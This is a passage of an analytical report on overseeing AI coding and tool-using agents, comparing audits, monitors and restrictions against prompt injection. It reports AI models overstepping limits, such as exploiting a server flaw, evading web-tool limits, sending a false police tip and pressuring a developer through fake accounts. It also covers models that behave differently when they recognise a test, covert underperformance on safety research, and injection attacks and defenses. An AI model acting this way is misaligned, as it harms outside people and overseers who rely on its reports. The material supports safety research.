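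Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other developers, 67 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review does not replace checking actions, because an agent can read a password or delete data without leaving a sign in the finished code.

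Across the whole sample, 36 percent of developers often approved access to the internet or outside tools without close review, and 21 percent did the same for requests to read secrets or other sensitive files. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with more safeguards.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

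Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were more careful about approving four types of action, including destructive commands. This may mean that people review better when they have something specific to check, or only that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

These results are developers' own reports of their habits, and the sample, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, doesn't represent all developers. The survey also didn't measure how many of the approved actions were harmful. Most of the answers concern approval before an action, so they are evidence about human attention, not about audits afterward.

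Sixty-nine percent of the developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Only 20 percent said they logged or audited their agents' actions, even though software can keep a log automatically and an auditor can do little without one.

Agents also shift people's work toward supervision. Most developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses described agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Many of these developers therefore want agents that are easier to check as well as more reliable.

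### Incidents that developers found late

Even AI companies, which have far more resources for review than most of their customers, have found serious problems late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

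In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

More reviewers might have found the tip sooner, but a network rule could have prevented it. Sending a form to an outside website is a consequential action that software can block without evaluating the text. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

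Anthropic took about seven months to find another incident. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found these three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found others from evaluations with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January.

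The number of transcripts contributed to this failure, because there were so many that Anthropic, wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, had used an AI agent to search for the relevant ones. But a reliable record of which evaluations could reach the internet would have identified the missing transcripts without anyone having to read them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

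Earlier detection doesn't help if nobody acts on it. OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems would tamper with them. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In October, METR published a review of this part of Anthropic's risk report.

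In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the report's public version.

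This is a serious problem for auditing as a main safeguard, because an assurance that depends on a model's limited ability weakens with each more capable model. But the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence without collecting their own. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither.

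Redactions can be a larger obstacle for people who want to check an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't fully check how it reached them.

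### Models that recognize tests

Audits can also be wrong if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code.

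The institute later replayed the situation with other models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The drop is compatible with both explanations. Researchers could learn more by making the tests harder to recognize and seeing whether the attack rate rises again.

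In March, METR (2026) saw a risk that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations an auditor wants to test. If it never recognizes a test, the auditor needs about 300 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those, the auditor sees misbehavior in only 0.1 percent of tests and needs about 3,000 for the same chance. An automated auditor can run that many, but if the model recognizes every test and behaves well each time, no number of tests will reveal the misbehavior.

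Monitoring real work avoids the need for artificial tests, but some misbehavior is still hard to detect. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI called it capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

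As with other sandbagging, one failed attempt is weak evidence, but comparing many similar tasks exposes a gap. If the graded items were independent, an auditor would need about 500 under each description for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level. Someone has to suspect the difference and prepare matched tasks to test for it, so reading more ordinary logs might never reveal it.

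### When the log shows an authorized call

A basic log of an agent's actions records which tool it called, with what arguments, under whose credentials and whether the call succeeded. If hidden instructions make an agent send private data through a tool it is allowed to use, these entries can all look normal. Whether the call is harmful depends on what the agent read beforehand and what the user wanted, and the log may contain neither.

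Anthropic gives the example of a trusted connection to GitHub that loads a project's description into the model's context. The connection can pass every malware check even if the description contains an attacker's instructions. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

The Project X task has the same problem. A basic log shows one successful message to the manager, whether the summary is accurate or repeats the attacker's false claim. An auditor who also has the emails could trace the claim to the attacker. If the log kept information-flow labels, it would immediately show that the summary contained untrusted material, though not whether the claim was false. A useful audit therefore depends partly on decisions developers make before the agent runs.

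Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a more secure log. Trusted software signs a receipt for every tool call, containing the tool's name, the time, and short digital fingerprints of the arguments and the result. If someone later alters an entry, the signature no longer matches. These receipts could help expose falsified records such as those in the Hugging Face incident, if the software recorded the command the computer actually ran. They wouldn't reveal an injected leak, because the receipt for that call would be genuine. An auditor would also still need a saved copy of what the agent read and wrote, because the original text can't be recovered from a fingerprint.

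### Whether AI reviewers remove the human limit

Language models can read far more than people can, so the 333 hours in the opening example may not be a lasting obstacle. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes each, people would have needed about 307,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work for one person.

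The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is strong evidence that AI reviewers can handle the volume, but weaker evidence that they miss few incidents. Four incidents from the same evaluation partner are a small and probably similar set, and Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the first scan had flagged.

AI reviewers could reduce the work in the opening example just as sharply. Suppose a second model reviews the roughly 10,000 alarms, keeps 90 percent of the real ones and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones. People would then have about 107 alarms to review, which would take less than four hours. But the two models together would miss about 2.5 of the ten harmful actions a day, instead of 1.7. This calculation assumes that the second model doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If it does, it may repeat many of the false alarms. In either case,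 it can't correct the first model's misses because it reviews only the alarms.

GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, which is a reason for caution about accuracy. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a newsletter, reports that it also repeatedly left out evidence and was too confident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI provided more complete data. A better reviewer might have made fewer errors, but it still couldn't have reported evidence missing from the data it was given.

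An AI reviewer can also become a target. Anthropic's staff used the company's Slack to discuss the phishing prompt from their February exercise. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might have followed the prompt's instructions to steal credentials. The staff added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. An AI auditor that reads an attacker's messages faces the same danger, so it needs its own restrictions, such as having no tools that can send data out.

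AI reviewers therefore largely solve the problem of having too much to read, but not the problems of missing records, shared blind spots or slow responses.

### Failures of scale and failures of practice

Adding reviewers, human or AI, helps only with some of these failures.

| Finding | Main problem | Would more reviewers have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't read all agent-written code line by line | Scale | Yes, if the extra reviewers are accurate |
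| Few developers log or audit agents' actions | Practice | No, because they would have few records to review |
| Anthropic found the January incident in August | Practice, made worse by scale | Only if they had searched the right transcripts |
| Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip | Probably practice | Perhaps, but a network rule could have prevented it |
| Monitors mostly missed Astra's weaker safety work | Missing information | Probably not without matched tasks to compare |
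| An injected leak appears as an authorized call | Missing information | No, unless the log includes what the agent read |

The failures of practice don't clearly favor restricted agents over audited ones. The configuration mistake that connected Claude to the internet was a failed restriction, and review eventually found it. A company that loses track of which evaluations have internet access could also make mistakes in its policy checks. Restrictions have an advantage where a simple rule can work before anyone notices a problem, but someone still has to check that the rule is in force.

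### What a fair comparison would need

These incidents don't show whether the same agent would have done less harm, or less useful work, under a different design. Gupta comes closer to testing this, with 150 runs that compare ordinary log monitoring with signed receipts and small auditing agents. In the results table, the average time to detect a problem falls from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, a drop of 45 percent, but Gupta reports an improvement of 12.4 percent in the text. The false alarm rate is also under 7 percent in the text but 9 percent in the table. Even consistent figures wouldn't settle the question, because the test doesn't measure how much harm happened before detection or how many tasks the agents completed.

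A fair comparison would test two versions of an agent built on the same model, one with restrictions and one with wide freedom and the best available audit. Both would face the same tasks and attacks, with the same total budget for computing and people's time, including time spent writing rules and reviewing alarms. The researchers would measure completed tasks, false alarms, legitimate actions blocked and the harm done before anyone stopped it. Attackers could adapt to each defense. The monitors' developers would not be shown the attacks in advance, because OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have caught the Hugging Face agents benefited from hindsight.

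Because harmful actions are rare, the comparison requires a large number of actions. To distinguish a design that catches 83 percent of harmful actions from one that catches 90 percent, with the same 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 370 harmful actions for each design. If ten in every million actions are harmful, that means 37 million actions per design. Researchers could instead plant harmful actions and hide them from the reviewers, much as Anthropic did with its deliberately trained saboteurs. But planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, and a model that detects the experiment may behave better than usual.

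Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, argues that researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. However, researchers can already compare the two designs on definite harms, such as how much private data reaches an attacker.

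## How much ability each restriction costs

A fair comparison also has to count how many tasks each design completes. The published figures seem to conflict, but much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Prudentia completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL, which also tracks labels on data, completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark.

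### Tasks an agent can plan in advance

An agent that chooses every tool call before reading untrusted text loses little ability on data-independent tasks, where the user's request already determines the calls. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the agent can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Using a different definition, Costa and colleagues classed more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent.

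A benchmark's average hides this difference. Suppose a share d of the tasks needs replanning, and a restriction lowers the completion rate by A points on those tasks and by B points on the others. The average loss is

d × A + (1 − d) × B.

Suppose a restriction lowers an agent's score by 50 points on tasks that need replanning and by 5 points on other tasks. On a benchmark with AgentDojo's share of replanning tasks, 6 in 97, the overall loss is about 8 points. If half of the tasks need replanning, the loss is 27.5 points. A developer therefore can't rely on a benchmark's measure of the loss without knowing how closely its tasks resemble the agent's real work.

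### Ten defenses on open-ended tasks

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and all of them require replanning. For instance, a bank responds to a payment of more than $500 by emailing a one-time password, which the agent has to find and enter even though the user's request doesn't mention it. The bank's message is an instruction from outside, so an agent that ignores all such instructions can't finish the task. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases.

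The main results cover ten defenses and four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The percentages in the table are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model trained from Llama.

| Defense | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
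| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspected injections | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters out suspected injections | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
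| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| CaMeL | Writes the whole program before reading any data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | Sets and updates rules on which tools may run | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then reviews departures from the plan | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The designs that limit an agent's actions stopped most attacks but also prevented much of the work. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but were needed later. Progent had trouble assigning permissions across many tools, and over a long task it blocked almost every useful one. DRIFT kept more of the agent's ability because it could approve some changes to the plan. Two of the filters failed instead because they couldn't distinguish a helpful instruction from an attack.

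CaMeL scored zero with all four models. DRIFT completed 36.7 percent of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.5, somewhat better than with GPT-4o, but unprotected agents using those two models completed 51.7 and 60.0 percent. Meta SecAlign had the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed 55 percent of tasks, compared with 10 percent for the Llama model it came from, though 9 percent of attacks still succeeded.

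Li and colleagues chose older models for the main comparison because developers had probably trained newer ones on these well-known attacks. Their additional tests show that restrictions still reduce a better model's ability to complete tasks. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7 percent of tasks without protection, 28.3 percent with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, so there was little for the restrictions to prevent. New attacks written for these scenarios raised that figure only to 3 percent. But Li and colleagues consider the available attacks weak, so these low rates are poor evidence of how the agent would handle a determined attacker.

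Two features of the benchmark make the loss of ability look especially large. Every task requires the kind of replanning that CaMeL's fixed plan rules out, so its score of zero follows almost directly from its design. The agents also had instructions never to ask the user for confirmation, because they often stopped to ask and left the task unfinished. A real user could have approved some of the steps that these defenses blocked.

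### When the agent cannot recover from a block

A check can also reduce an agent's ability if the agent doesn't know what to do after a refusal. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this on τ-bench (tau-bench), where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and must follow written procedures, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. The study covered 2,970 conversations with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the checked versions, the same model planned each step, wrote the tool call and judged whether the call was acceptable, and it could try again after a rejection.

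On the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94 percent of its own forbidden calls, yet in most settings, fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both correctly and without a violation. Blocking doesn't explain this low rate, because the agents rarely completed tasks safely even without checks. They safely completed 0 to 2.6 percent of tasks without checks and 0 to 5.3 percent with them, depending on the model and setting. The share of tasks completed, safely or not, changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. The checks clearly increased computation, with agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

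Most of the unsafe successes come from invented identifiers. In one unchecked conversation, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the tool accepted it, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in about 94 percent of its retail conversations. The judge apparently missed most of them, so the 94 percent of calls it intercepted must come from a narrower set of violations.

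Ordinary software could do this check better than a language model by requiring every identifier in a tool call to match one that an earlier tool result returned. Sah and colleagues proposed such a rule but did not test it.

When the judge rejected an action, the agent sometimes found a safe way to finish the task. In one airline conversation, it tried to change a flight without verifying the customer, was rejected, then asked for identification and completed the task properly. The agent succeeded in 21.3 percent of conversations with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7 percent of those with only rejections, and 7.7 percent of those with both. It succeeded in only one of the 28 conversations where the judge rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason.

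Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their survey but give it their lowest rating for certainty, because it rests on one unreplicated study. The models in that study were also weak. By comparison, the best agent in the TACIT experiments completed more than three-quarters of the retail tasks on the related τ²-bench. The study is good evidence that a small model judges its own calls poorly, but it provides little evidence about how much ability a strong agent would lose under a fixed rule.

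### Newer designs with smaller losses

Two designs from late 2026 did better on AgentDyn. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that, just before each call, traces whether secret or untrusted data could have influenced the call and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes. Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE lowered task scores by no more than three percentage points while stopping most attacks. In another test, an automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE.

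*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option besides the usual allow or deny. If a call lacks something the agent could still obtain, the gate makes it wait. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email gives a false address for her and says it has already been verified. SecureGARD holds the call until the agent looks Dora up in the contact list, then denies it because the addresses don't match. If they had matched, the agent could have continued. No attack achieved its goal against SecureGARD on any of three benchmarks.

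The table shows the percentage of AgentDyn tasks completed with and without each design. The SecureGARD figures come from runs without attacks.

| Design and model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| PACE, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| PACE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B | 63.4 | 60.5 |
| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B, smaller set of cases | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| SecureGARD, Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.3 | 26.7 |
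| SecureGARD, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 | 20.0 |

Without attacks, SecureGARD completes more tasks than the four earlier designs it was compared with, including DRIFT, which completed 11.7 percent with Qwen3.8-Flash. It still loses more than half of the tasks that the unprotected agent can do. On AgentDojo under attack, however, it completed 69.8 percent of tasks with the same model, compared with 69.9 percent without protection. This fits the view that the loss depends on how many tasks need replanning.

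PACE seems to break that pattern because it loses little ability, but this result has two qualifications. First, on the smaller set of cases that the researchers used to test each component, the full system completed half as many AgentDyn tasks as the unprotected agent. They attribute this larger loss to a different mix of tasks. Second, the experiments used a more permissive version of PACE than the one with the strongest guarantee. In the tested version, a call that fails the data check can still run if the user's request authorizes it, but the proof about data paths holds only if such calls stay blocked. With the data check alone, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks, so nobody has yet shown that PACE can provide the full guarantee with only a small loss.

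PACE also relied on policies and tool descriptions prepared for each benchmark, whereas SecureGARD learned its rules from AgentDojo and applied them unchanged to AgentDyn. Some of PACE's advantage may therefore come from the work people did to write those policies, which task scores don't measure.

### Planning before seeing the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, but writes its whole plan before it sees anything. Such agents seem especially unsuited to advance planning because what they should click depends on what appears. The plan is therefore a program with many branches, and text on the screen can't add new ones. While the program runs, a separate vision model supplies details such as where a button is or whether a cookie banner is visible, and ordinary software uses them to choose among the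 branches.

These plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo plans. About half of each plan consists of fallback steps that a given run never uses. Writing branches for likely problems raised the completion rate on the same 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, from 18.3 percent with a simpler planning prompt to 58.3 percent.

The researchers report that the design retains up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. This figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that an unrestricted agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the restricted version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31, or 28 percent, on the first. The first-attempt figure matters more for tasks like sending a payment, which a user can't let an agent try several times, than for tasks like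 changing a font. But it somewhat exaggerates the loss, since the unrestricted agent would probably also fail some of the 109 tasks if it tried them again.

The reported gain for UI-TARS, a small model, also depends on repeated attempts. The unrestricted agent completed 60 of the 339 tasks that software could score. The version that planned ahead completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts.

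Planning once also uses fewer tokens than planning at every step. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version modeled on FIDES, which calls the planner again after each action, used 29.6 times as many.

An attacker can still mislead the vision model. Many plans include a branch for closing cookie banners, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can make the agent click through to the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering. They tested two defenses, checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both. The agent therefore loses a lot of ability in exchange for a guarantee about which actions are in the plan, but not about whether each click lands where the user would want.

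### Counting the user's approvals

All these comparisons give the unprotected agent credit for every task it completes. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is unfair because many real agents ask a person before taking a consequential action. Studies usually count a protected agent's task only if the agent needed no approvals, but they count an unprotected agent's task as if a person had approved every action it took.

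They propose two measures that treat both agents alike. Let vᵢ be the number of calls in task i that need a person's approval. For an agent with information-flow labels, these are the calls that fail the policy check. For an agent without labels, they are all its consequential calls. If there are n tasks, then

human-approval load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks

completion with at most k approvals = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

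An email might contain a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The email is harmless but labeled untrusted, so if the agent reads it, the user has to approve all ten actions. The agent could instead ask the user to endorse the email, which changes its label to trusted and lets the agent carry out all ten items. This reduces the user's load from ten approvals to one, so the task now counts as completed with at most one approval.

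Endorsement makes each decision more important. If the user skims the email and endorses it without noticing an eleventh item that an attacker added, the agent will carry out that item too. With separate requests, the user would have seen the malicious action on its own, but might still have approved it after approving several harmless ones.

Prudentia can choose between these options. Its instructions require it to explain why it needs to open a variable containing untrusted text, and to list the calls it expects to make afterward, before opening it. If it only has to show the text to the user, it opens the variable without asking, because no later action will need a trusted context. It never asks for a general release of secret data. Kolluri and colleagues left that option out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user approves each disclosure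 separately.

The table gives their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo without attacks. The basic agent with labels has policy checks but can't hide untrusted text from the planner.

| Agent | Human-approval load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
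| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

When neither agent may ask for approval, FIDES completes 57.1 percent of tasks and the basic agent completes 35.1 percent, a lead of 22 points for FIDES. The basic agent completes only the tasks that it can do without any consequential action. The usual comparison uses the basic agent's 72.3 percent instead, which puts FIDES 15 points behind. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites, the basic agent needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the site and model, while Prudentia needed none.

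Prudentia's advantage requires a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5 percent of tasks without approval, fewer than FIDES's 50.3 percent. With the same model, Prudentia's average cost per task was also roughly four to ten times that of the basic labeled agent, though still less than seven cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

The load measure leaves out some of the work people would do. It excludes failed tasks, in which agents often kept proposing actions that broke the policy, and is calculated as if users approve the right calls. An agent can also lower its load by completing fewer tasks, so the number is meaningful only alongside a completion rate.

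The argument is persuasive when users approve every consequential action. It is weaker for the many users who let their agents act without approval or use something like Claude Code's auto mode. For them, an unprotected agent does complete its tasks without interruptions, but some attacks succeed. On AgentDyn, an unprotected GPT-5.1 agent completed 61.7 percent of tasks without an attack, and 5 percent of attacks succeeded. That attack success rate might be acceptable for comparing prices in online shops but not for handling a company's confidential email.

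A few user approvals might also recover many of the tasks that protected agents lost on AgentDyn. For example, a user could endorse the bank's email with the one-time password and let the agent continue. The size of any gain is unknown because Kolluri and colleagues didn't run AgentDyn, and the agents in that benchmark had instructions not to ask for confirmation.

### Costs of the five designs

Researchers have measured the effect on task completion most often for fixed rules. The sandbox figures in earlier sections cover unused access and fewer permission prompts, so they don't show how many tasks an agent could no longer finish. Readable reasoning and small steps can preserve ability but use more computation, which a completion rate alone doesn't measure.

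| Design | What is lost | Where the loss is greatest | Size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on actions | Steps that depend on untrusted text | Open-ended tasks that need replanning | From almost nothing with Prudentia on AgentDojo to every task with CaMeL on AgentDyn | Moderate: several benchmarks and many models, but simulated tasks and conflicting results |
| Typed tools | Free use of the shell, and some accuracy in small models | Coding | 1.6 points on SWE-bench Lite, possibly by chance; gains of 0.8 to 3.7 points in customer service | Limited: mostly one research team, and the benchmark data had no protective wrapper |
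| Sandboxes | Access to outside websites, local programs and the user's other files | Open web research and work across many applications | Unknown in completed tasks | Weak: company reports and measurements of unused access |
| Readable reasoning | Computation, or ability if the developer uses a weaker model | The hardest tasks, which a smaller model can't do | Varies by model; the monitorability tax has no single value | Moderate for the link between longer reasoning and easier monitoring, weak for the cost in everyday work |
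| Small, checkable steps | Shared context, and computation for repeated votes | Long texts and irregular projects | About four times the computation for a four-vote lead; the loss of accuracy on irregular work is unknown | Limited: strong results on a puzzle and multiplication, little on ordinary agent tasks |

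## Can the rules be written down?

A policy check can leave an agent's abilities almost intact and still be useless if the policy is wrong. Checking is easy only when someone has supplied an exact specification, and people rarely state exactly what they want from an agent.

### What the user means and what the software compares

In the Project X task, the user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager". The request, the policy and the software's check each express something different:

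| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| What the user means | The manager gets an accurate, useful account of the project, and nobody learns anything they shouldn't |
| What the policy says | Only the user's manager may receive the summary |
| What the software enforces | The recipients field matches the address that the company directory lists for the manager |

The policy doesn't cover accuracy or discretion. If one of the emails mentions a colleague's illness, the agent can repeat it in the summary without breaking the policy, so even a perfect gate guarantees only that actions are authorized. The software then looks up a person's address in the directory, and if the directory is out of date, the address may belong to the user's previous manager.

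The care robot in Bensalem and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents' hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Software can easily check the rooms and the deadline, but someone has to decide what counts as needing water or disturbing a resident. Bensalem and colleagues list automatically translating informal wishes and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. ShieldAgent, a system they cite, recovered 90.1 percent of the rules in policy documents. At that rate, it would miss about five rules in a policy of 50.

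### Translating plain language into formal rules

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the bottleneck for the whole field. In May 2026, they searched six databases for work from 2022 onward on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents may do. They screened 71 records, read 47 in full and kept 38.

On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which tells a planning program the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. Translations usually follow the formal language's grammar, so software accepts them even when their meaning is wrong. For example, a rule that the user must approve the summary before the agent sends it could become a rule that the user must have approved some summary, even a different one.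 A verifier could then correctly prove that the agent obeys the wrong rule.

Even a much better translator might not be good enough for a long policy. If errors are independent, a 20-rule policy has a 95 percent chance of containing no mistakes only if each rule has about a 99.7 percent chance of being right.

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for their nine main claims on GRADE, a scale developed for medical research. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow areas. Of the 38 studies, they rated the risk of bias as low in 6, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other 6 made no testable claims about verification.

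One person selected the review's studies in ten days, without a publicly registered plan. Three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed closely (a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The figures are therefore good evidence that translation often failed, but not a reliable estimate of how often today's models would fail on an email policy.

### When the request leaves the action open

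Sometimes the user's request contains no exact rule to translate. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' tasks by how much the user specifies. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Type of task | Example | What the request settles |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Email Ann that the meeting is at three" | The tool, the recipient and the message |
| Parameters open | "Pay the bill in this file" | The tool, but not the payee or the amount |
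| Action open | "Do what Bob's email asks" | Neither the tool nor its arguments |

AutoDojo tests agents' defenses with prompt injections that adapt to those defenses. It builds on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, whose attacks are fixed. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier injections with their scores, analyzes why some scored higher, and writes a new one. AutoDojo then plants the new injection in text that the agent reads during several tasks and counts how often the agent obeys it. The attacker isn't told which defense the agent has, only how many attempts succeed. This is realistic because someone trying to redirect payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive.

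Ma and colleagues ran these adaptive attacks against ten defenses and five models. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, let 28 percent of the adaptive ones through. Of the five defenses that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent also held up against the adaptive ones, but it blocked most of the useful work on AgentDyn.

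Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the action open. Ma and colleagues note that people typically use agents this way, leaving the details to the agent. They also point out that defenses can restrict an agent's actions without recognizing an injection, but they need a clear specification of the actions the user intended.

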